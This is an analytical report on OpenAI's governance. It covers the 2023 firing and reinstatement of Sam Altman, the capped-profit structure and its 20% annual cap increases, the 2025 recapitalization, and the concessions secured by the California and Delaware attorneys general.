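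The directors agreed late on Tuesday, and they obtained some concessions. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Two outsiders joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a non-voting board observer. Altman and Taylor announced these terms on 29 November in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. They thanked the departing directors and promised an independent review, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

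### How many employees signed

Published counts of the signatures range from about 500 to 747, mostly because they were taken at different times of day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reproduces an early report of 505 signatures out of 700 employees. McKay updated *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* throughout that Monday, reporting more than 650 by 11:45 a.m., more than 700 by 2:11 p.m. and more than 737 by the evening. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives 738 at 5:10 p.m. Eastern time. A figure of 745 is also widely repeated, and The Irish Times, citing people with direct knowledge, reported 747 by the end of the day.

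The estimate of the workforce also rose during the day, from 700 to about 770. Using the higher estimate, the early count was about 66% of staff rather than 72%, and the last count was about 97%. All the figures are consistent with a single list that grew over one day. They do not show how many people would have left, because the board gave way before anyone had to decide.

### What employees stood to gain

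OpenAI's employees had an unusually large and immediate financial interest in the outcome. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was in its final stages and might close the next month, but was in doubt because of the dismissal. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale was back on track after Altman's return. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more. At the end of November, Newsio (2023) carried a CNBC report that the price had not changed.

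If 770 employees had shared $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real amounts would have varied widely, because other investors could also sell and some employees owned far more stock than others. Many employees could expect the cash within weeks, but it depended on outside investors remaining confident in the company.

The employees' financial interest does not prove that they acted for money. In their letter, they wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had undermined "our mission and company", and that the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI. The board had given them little reason to think otherwise, because it had accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself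 as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). His stake was worth about $7 billion by then (ABC7 News, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), but that figure does not show what it was worth in 2023.

Fear and social pressure may also have played a part. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had been afraid of retaliation if they did not support Altman. The Irish Times reported that colleagues had pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides. Once news sites reported that 700 of 770 people had signed, the others must have known their absence would be noticeable.

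Signing was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had promised everyone a job and the chief executive of Salesforce had offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay. Leaving would have reduced the value of any OpenAI shares employees still held, so for those with a lot of stock, threatening to leave made most sense if they expected the board to back down. Money, loyalty to Altman and anger at the board were all reasons to sign. The published counts do not separate employees with shares to sell from recent hires with none, so they do not show which motive mattered most.

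### The WilmerHale review and the new board

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024.

OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's findings is more favorable to the old board than its reputation at the time would suggest. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman. They had believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

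WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors had dismissed Altman. It found that they had hurried, had given important stakeholders no notice, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman answer their concerns. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors and customers.

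The summary's best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", clears him of less than it might seem to. The bylaws let directors dismiss a chief executive without cause, so the board could legally remove him even if it did not have to. The summary also does not state whether the particular allegations against him were true. A committee of two directors oversaw the inquiry, and both had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but had been too removed from the process to judge the investigation's integrity.

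After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat, less than four months after he had lost it. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a committee on mission and strategy.

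Taylor had promised a board whose experience would range "from technology to safety to policy". OpenAI's announcement in March listed the new directors' backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance, but none in AI safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that after Altman's return she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Only D'Angelo remained of the four directors who had removed Altman.

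Since October 2025, OpenAI has required a two-thirds vote of the for-profit company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, which cites an analysis by an expert witness for Musk. The new threshold is generally harder to reach, but it would not have prevented Altman's dismissal in 2023, because all three non-employee directors wanted him out and would not have needed Sutskever's vote.

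### What participants said under oath

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury heard from most of the people involved in the crisis. Toner testified by video that the directors dismissed Altman over what they called "a pattern of behavior" rather than for any single reason, Ortutay and O'Brien report. The pattern concerned his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. The process began partly when Sutskever confided his own worries to her. She had already given examples in 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

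In video testimony, McCauley connected these complaints to the corporate structure. She had joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit that its founders had designed to resist pressure from investors. But she said the design relied on management to keep the board informed, and by 2023 the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. According to the Mendocino Voice, she also said doubts were growing about whether the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

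The most detailed evidence is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors in 2023. Press reports describe a file of about 70 pages, which may include a second memo he wrote about Brockman. Sutskever begins the 52-page memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear".

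During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer exposed serious weaknesses in the memo. Most or all of its screenshots and several of its stories came from Murati. Sutskever had repeated her account of why Altman left a previous job but had not checked it with the colleague who told her. Sutskever also had not spoken to several other people he named as witnesses, and he knew of no discussion among the directors about speaking to them. When the lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

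One of the untested claims was directly about safety. Murati had told Sutskever that Altman misrepresented a colleague's opinion about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed an internal safety review. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but had not learned any facts that changed his view. He called the board's process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

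Sutskever still owned OpenAI stock when he testified, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His criticism of the old board's process, which suited the company, is therefore less persuasive than his confirmation that he had considered Altman a liar and had wanted him gone.

Murati supported the main complaint in recorded testimony. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony makes the memo more credible, but it is not fully independent confirmation because she was the memo's main source. Altman denied the charge. According to ABC7 News, he called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings", and said he had not been trying to deceive the board.

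In his testimony, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the board's handling of the crisis "amateur city" and said he could never get clear reasons from the directors, Courthouse News reports. He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave en masse, and offered jobs to Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* quotes him as saying he also wanted to help the board regain control of its employees.

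The offer had the opposite effect on the board. Toner testified that Microsoft's readiness to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft may also have influenced the choice of new directors. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about the conditions for his return, which included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. GeekWire reported that the trial also revealed internal Microsoft messages about possible OpenAI board members. Altman said that the board had invited him back and that he returned because he cared about the mission and the people.

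### Did the structure fail?

Many people who worry about AI risk concluded that it did. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) recalls Altman's remark that the board could fire him and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's reply: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Ord's view explains the outcome well. People with no vote on the board reversed its decision, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats. The bylaws gave the board control over who was chief executive, but they could not make 770 employees keep working for the company.

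It explains less well why the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. No court had ordered them to, and nobody could outvote them. If Toner's account is right, they changed their minds partly for the sake of the mission. If the staff had all accepted Microsoft's offer of jobs, they would have gone on building the same technology at an ordinary corporation with no charity controlling it. A director could reasonably prefer that Altman return to OpenAI, under a new board and subject to an investigation, rather than go to Microsoft without either. This reasoning defends the directors' judgment, but it also implies that the safeguard is unreliable, because a rich enough partner can defeat a dismissal by offering everyone a job.

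Others blame the directors more than the structure. They argue that the board's legal power to dismiss Altman worked on Friday, and that the board then wasted it. WilmerHale's findings and Sutskever's testimony support this view. The directors had not checked their evidence or prepared Microsoft and the staff, and they had chosen an interim chief executive who within two days was trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Poor preparation explains why the board's support collapsed so fast. If the board had documented its case and chosen a committed successor, it might have kept the support of more of the staff.

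However, the board had reasons for some of what looks like incompetence. Directors who believed that Altman would suppress any inquiry could not easily question his colleagues first. Consulting Microsoft would have given it time to prepare a response, and perhaps an informal veto. Even if the directors had explained themselves well, the share sale would still have been pending and Microsoft could have made the same offer. It is also worrying if the safeguard works only when a few part-time directors handle a corporate crisis almost perfectly, since most boards would be doing it for the first time. The board probably lost its chance of keeping part of the staff through its mistakes, though no one can know whether keeping them would have been enough.

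Another objection is that the crisis was not a contest between safety and profit. The board's statement was about candour, and WilmerHale ruled out product safety and the pace of development as causes. Nobody has produced evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular release, or that they gave up a particular sum of money for safety. At the time, Fortune reported anonymous claims that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how fast to commercialize AI, but the later testimony is mainly about honesty and management.

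Candour and safety are hard to separate completely, though. A board that meets a few times a year learns about most risks from the chief executive, so it cannot judge whether a model is safe if it doesn't trust him. Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety procedures. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive bypassing a safety review, even if the model turned out to be harmless. He was assuming that Musk's side would prove the facts, and Sutskever's testimony shows how uncertain it was that a review had been bypassed.

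The dispute over motives also matters less for the reversal than for the dismissal. Whatever the directors' reasons, investors wanted Altman back, employees had a share sale at risk, and Microsoft had a $13 billion commitment to protect. The episode is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure can overturn a board's decision. It is much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's directors would have done if asked to delay a profitable but dangerous model, or how employees would have responded. Some of the 747 signatories might have refused to sign if the board had shown them proof of a serious danger. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting OpenAI be destroyed would serve its mission, but that in November 2023 he "definitely" did not think it would.

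## OpenAI's limit on investors' profits

OpenAI adopted the cap on investors' profits in 2019, partly to weaken financial motives. The cap only limited what investors could gain and gave nobody a vote or a veto. Investors and employees still had a great deal of money at stake when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025 and gave the nonprofit ordinary stock instead.

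### How the cap worked

OpenAI agreed a cap with each investor in advance, as a multiple of the money invested. If V is what the investor's stake turns out to be worth, I is the sum invested and m is the cap multiple, then:

- the investor receives the smaller of V and m × I;
- the nonprofit receives the rest, V − m × I, or nothing if V is below the cap.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round, when returns were capped at 100 times the investment, could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake grew to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the remaining $500 million. If the stake reached only $900 million, the investor would keep all of it.

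The formula treats each stake separately, but by 2023 the nonprofit would receive the residual profits only after OpenAI had paid every investor its "target redemption amount", in effect the investor's cap in dollars. These amounts totaled $275 billion. Schizer, Musk's expert witness, explained the terms at the 2026 trial, California Insider reported.

The nonprofit also had a target of $6.08 billion, in return for intellectual property that the agreement valued at $60.8 million. The target was 100 times that value, the same multiple as the first investors' cap, but only about 2.2% of the total. Microsoft's target was 15 times as large, and Schizer questioned whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth that much more.

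### Lower caps for later investors

The limited public information suggests that later investors accepted lower multiples, as OpenAI had expected. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The post calls the label "capped-profit company" misleading because OpenAI negotiated each cap separately and did not publish the results.

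Microsoft was not among the investors with the hundredfold cap, according to Fortune (2019). Its terms came out at the trial, through a January 2023 memo to its board. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirms the main figure: Microsoft aimed for $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times its money. (The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

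A cap of seven times is much stricter than one of 100 times, but Microsoft could also profit in ways the cap did not limit. In July 2019 its finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she did not think it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected the main profit to come from selling computing power to OpenAI through Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, GeekWire reports.

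Microsoft also had influence over the cap itself. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave limited partners approval rights over major decisions, including changes to the company's structure and payouts to partners. Their votes depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could veto changes to a structure meant to restrain investors.

### A cap that rose by 20% a year

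In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI did not announce the change. The trial confirmed it, at least for Microsoft, because a footnote in the 2023 memo described the annual increase. GeekWire noted that this could roughly double the $92 billion cap within four years. The increase was in addition to adjustments for inflation.

If the rule also applied to the first investors, ten increases would raise their hundredfold cap to 100 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 619-fold. The investor who put in $10 million could then collect up to $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. In the earlier example, the third increase would already raise the investor's limit to $1.73 billion. That is more than the whole stake is worth, so the nonprofit would get nothing instead of $500 million unless the stake had grown in the meantime.

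Some increase in the cap is defensible. A fixed limit loses value while an investor waits, so an investor close to the cap would want OpenAI to pay out early and might resist a delay for safety testing. But 20% a year is far more than inflation. At that rate, the public's surplus from a stake already past its cap would shrink unless the stake kept growing quickly.

### What the cap could do for safety

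The cap could lead an investor to reject a gamble on extreme success. Suppose the same investor, with $10 million at stake, could get a certain $400 million from a careful release, or a 10% chance of $5 billion and a 90% chance of nothing from a rushed one. Without a cap, the rushed release is worth $500 million on average, so an investor who looks only at averages prefers it. With the hundredfold cap, the best outcome pays $1 billion and the average falls to $100 million, so the same investor prefers the careful release.

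If the rushed release offers a 50% chance of $900 million instead, its average is $450 million and the cap has no effect, so the investor still prefers to rush. Below the limit, every extra dollar goes to the investor, as in an ordinary company, and for most of the time the cap existed, OpenAI was trying to earn the billions it would need to reach that limit. Murati testified that in 2022 the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, because Altman had told employees that Microsoft's next investment depended on it.

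A lower multiple makes the cap relevant to more decisions, but it also makes investors harder to attract. The multiple also had no effect on the other reasons to hurry, such as competition with rival developers or Microsoft's cloud sales. The cap was a sensible answer to Altman's worry that one group of investors might own most of the future, but it was weak protection against a hasty product launch, even before the 20% rule.

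### The stake and warrant that replaced it

OpenAI converted everyone's capped interests into ordinary stock in the October 2025 recapitalization, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed. The nonprofit received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

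Microsoft gained immediately from the end of the cap, at least on paper. Its new stake was worth more than its $92 billion target, and would have been even if that target had been raised once by 20%, to $110 billion. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares at a set price. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) says the warrant is triggered if the share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years, which is about 16.6% growth a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, OpenAI would then be worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI says the number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds the trigger when the warrant expires, but it has not published the formula.

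The first public estimate of the warrant's value probably comes from the nonprofit's tax filing for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the filing lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are presumably the warrant, because a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants. The total made the nonprofit the largest charity in the United States by assets.

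The nonprofit's percentage stake has probably fallen since the recapitalization. In May 2026, California Insider reported testimony that the stake was approaching $200 billion, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion. A 26% stake would have been worth about $222 billion, so the figures suggest that sales of new shares to investors had diluted it to about 23%. This estimate uses rounded numbers, and the same article still gives the stake as 26%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. The listing would dilute the stake further if OpenAI sold new shares.

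Dilution lowers the nonprofit's portion of future profits, but doesn't necessarily make it poorer. Its stake rose from $130 billion to almost $200 billion in seven months or less, so each share gained about 50% if the nonprofit sold none. The share price would then need to grow by only about 14% a year to reach the warrant's trigger on time.

### Whether the public got a fair exchange

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argued that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and gave them up for much less than they were worth. He thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch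 from nonprofit status*, object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price. OpenAI answers that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Outsiders cannot check that advice as they could a published appraisal.

The table uses the trial figures to give a rough comparison of what the nonprofit would receive under the 2023 targets and with a 26% stake, at three possible values of OpenAI. It leaves out inflation adjustments, dilution, the warrant, and the claims of investors who came in after 2023.

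| Value of OpenAI | Old terms, targets unchanged | Old terms, after ten 20% increases | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $231 billion | At most $38 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | At most $38 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the targets had stayed the same, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit whenever OpenAI was worth more than about $360 billion. After ten increases under the 20% rule, that threshold would have been about $2.25 trillion. So two years before OpenAI dropped the cap, the rule had already taken away much of what the nonprofit could expect from an ordinary success.

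The table cannot show whether the exchange was fair at $500 billion, OpenAI's approximate value at the time, because OpenAI had raised more money since 2023 and those investors' claims would have reduced the figures for the old terms by an unknown amount. The critics' case is stronger if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. At $5 trillion, the nonprofit would need to own about two-thirds of the company to match even the less generous version of the old terms. The warrant would have to make up the difference, but it only begins to pay at around that value. Unless the warrant's undisclosed terms are extraordinarily generous, the public lost most of its claim on the profits that the cap was meant to redirect.

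OpenAI argues that the nonprofit now benefits from growth at every level, not just after investors have collected hundreds of billions of dollars. It says the stake and warrant together position the nonprofit to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. OpenAI also argues that conventional stock lets it raise money and recruit staff, and 26% of a company that can pay for its computers may be worth more than the surplus of one that cannot. Nadella made a similar point in court about Microsoft's $92 billion target, saying the return could just as easily have been zero.

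The nonprofit's finances support part of this defence. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, so six years of the profit cap had given it very little to spend. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, and by December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, 凤凰网 reports. It can sell stock to pay for more grants. Aguilar and Bracy point out that it could sell its whole equity stake and still control the business's board, because that power comes from a separate class of stock. But each share it sells reduces the public's claim on later profits.

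Another objection to the warrant came from Not For Private Gain, which warned that a tenfold target with a 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous would act for an organization that gains from a higher share price.

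OpenAI's wording makes this problem less severe than it sounds. If only the price at expiration counts, reaching the target in 2030 brings no extra shares unless the price is still that high in 2040, and a disaster in between could make the warrant worthless. The pressure would be greatest in the last few years, particularly if the price were just below the target. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had even more to gain from an enormous success, since it owned everything above the caps, but it had no deadline for achieving one.

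## Charity law and the attorneys general: OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization replaced the profit cap with ordinary stock and settled who would control the business. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.

### Why a charity cannot hand its assets to investors

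The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI (2017) filed with California's registry of charities describes the nonprofit as a non-stock corporation, so nobody owns shares in it. Its property must serve its charitable purpose. The directors may sell or exchange an asset, but the charity must receive fair value and use what it receives for the same purpose.

Two California cases illustrate what directors may not do. *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) concerned a nonprofit that had allegedly given charitable assets to its members for nothing. *In re Los Angeles County Pioneer Society* (1953) concerned a charity whose assets allegedly went to its members when it dissolved. OpenAI's lawyers discussed both cases in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They argued that OpenAI had done nothing similar. When the nonprofit moved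 assets into its for-profit arm in 2019, it received a stake of equal value, according to an independent valuation that its board had requested.

Fair value is much harder to establish when a charity gives up control. A charity that controls a leading AI company can influence what the company builds and when, and that influence has no market price. In February 2025 Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and OpenAI called the bid a sham. By May OpenAI had a better answer, because it had dropped its December 2024 plan for the nonprofit to give up control and the price was therefore irrelevant.

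Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which for OpenAI means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California.

The deal did not require a license from either attorney general. When nonprofit health providers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, officials relied on laws written for health facilities, and OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that those laws did not apply to an AI developer. Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings could still object and ultimately sue, which gave them considerable leverage. OpenAI's recent investors had made their money conditional on a prompt change of structure, so even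 a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could have been very expensive.

### From the December 2024 plan to the May 2025 reversal

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. Her office hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and worked with Bonta's office. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025) that his own investigation had lasted a year and a half.

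OpenAI announced its plan on 27 December 2024. A new PBC would "run and control" the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned stock, but with only the powers of a minority shareholder. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, they too would have lost most of their influence once the charity no longer controlled anything to do with AI.

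Opposition grew in April 2025. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. Former employees submitted a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. They called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it had helped OpenAI attract and keep staff. If they were right, that control also had some commercial value. Other former employees joined legal scholars and nonprofit groups in writing to both attorneys general.

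By then OpenAI had already considered a compromise for a different reason, to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. In February, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the company might give the nonprofit special voting rights. Not For Private Gain cites the Financial Times's observation that companies often use such rights to entrench their founders. These rights can protect the current directors from being replaced as well as protect the mission from investors.

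On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it had made after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. According to Delaware, OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. By both accounts, the officials played some part, but Musk's lawsuit and the public campaign were also pressuring OpenAI in the same months, so it is hard to say how much the officials achieved on their own.

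The critics did not think the reversal was enough. Not for Private Gain, which had warned about the weaker duties of a PBC's directors, pointed out that OpenAI could write a stricter duty into the certificate of incorporation, as it had in the agreement governing its existing business. Public Citizen also objected to the financial terms. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, and argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

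### OpenAI's case for the change

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed far more money than donors would give and that its unusual structure put investors off. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. By 2025 Google planned to spend $75 billion in one year and Meta up to $65 billion, while Musk had raised more than $12 billion for xAI. OpenAI told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them conventional shares. It warned that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

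This is a good argument for ordinary shares but a weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control. It became weaker still in March 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion even though the nonprofit could still replace the business's directors. Under the December plan, the charity would therefore have given up control that investors turned out not to require it to give up.

OpenAI also argued that a charity can properly pursue its mission through a business. It compared itself to Mozilla, whose foundation controls the company that develops the Firefox browser. The comparison rebuts the charge that charities may not run businesses, but little else. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside shareholders expecting a return, whereas outsiders and staff own about three-quarters of OpenAI's business.

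### What the attorneys general secured

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions. The table compares the nonprofit's position under the old structure, the abandoned plan and the final terms.

| Subject | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
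|---|---|---|---|
| Directors of the business | The nonprofit's board controlled the business directly | No special power for the nonprofit | Only the nonprofit appoints them; it can remove them at any time, and shareholders can remove some |
| Mission against profit | Mission first | Directors balance the two | Mission only, on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right, beyond its safety powers and its choice of directors |
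| OpenAI Charter | Took priority over investors' returns | Not mentioned | OpenAI Group must publish it and use its principles, but it is not in the certificate |
| Changes that need the nonprofit's approval | Major decisions in general, though investors could also veto some | None | Six kinds, including a change of mission or a sale of the company |
| Notice to California | No specific period agreed | None promised | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to certain changes |

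The concession on safety departs the most from ordinary PBC law. Normally, a PBC's directors may weigh shareholders' profits in every decision. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. In deciding whether to spend six months testing a finished model, for example, they could not count the lost revenue as a reason to release it. The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

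The MOU does not precisely define a safety or security issue. It covers everything the committee decides, but Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI Group's directors could therefore consider shareholders' interests when deciding whether to oppose an AI safety law, unless they treat the law itself as a safety issue.

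The nonprofit lost more control over AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts must verify any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft also kept some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, including products OpenAI develops after reaching AGI. The nonprofit can no longer count on keeping AGI off the market, though it can still replace the people who run the company.

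Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in Jennings's office who told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions". California's version requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which describes the principles the company will use to carry out the mission. Officials can therefore cite the Charter, but its promise to stop competing with a safer rival is no easier to enforce.

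The nonprofit must approve any change to OpenAI Group's mission or governance guidelines, and any sale of the company or its material assets. It must also approve new Class N stock (the stock that gives it control of OpenAI Group), most new shares that can vote for directors, and amendments that would specifically harm its Class N rights.

The nonprofit must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the most serious changes: a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, a material reduction in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice does not count until it includes all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine the change. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. The right to notice doesn't include a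 veto, so an attorney general who disliked a proposal would have about three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or go to court.

That limit matters because the nonprofit controls OpenAI Group only while it holds the Class N stock, and its board may decide to give the stock up. Giving it up would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. The directors would also have to show that the decision served the mission, since they owe fiduciary duties to the mission and the public. But the nonprofit's control is permanent only if its directors want to keep it or an attorney general makes them keep it.

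Bonta also obtained regular access to the company. Members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the business must be available every quarter. OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware's PBC statute requires.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete. Neither party can end the MOU alone, and OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it. Bonta can therefore enforce specific promises without first establishing how far his authority extends over a Delaware corporation, a question OpenAI's lawyers had left open in May.

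The officials also had more independent financial advice than some critics acknowledged. Moelis analyzed the transaction for Delaware, and Jennings said one of her aims was to have the nonprofit treated fairly in financial terms. But her announcement includes none of Moelis's figures.

### The shareholders' power to remove directors

Only the nonprofit can appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, as can shareholders by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12-month period.

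If every share has one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of all shares, the nonprofit's initial 26% could not block a removal by itself, since that would take more than a third. But its opponents would need both Microsoft's 27% and about 85% of the remaining shares.

These figures will change if OpenAI sells more stock. At 26%, the nonprofit can be outvoted only if holders of about 90% of the other shares agree. If its stake fell to 15%, about 78% would be enough. A stock market listing would probably also spread the shares among more people, which makes a campaign harder to organize.

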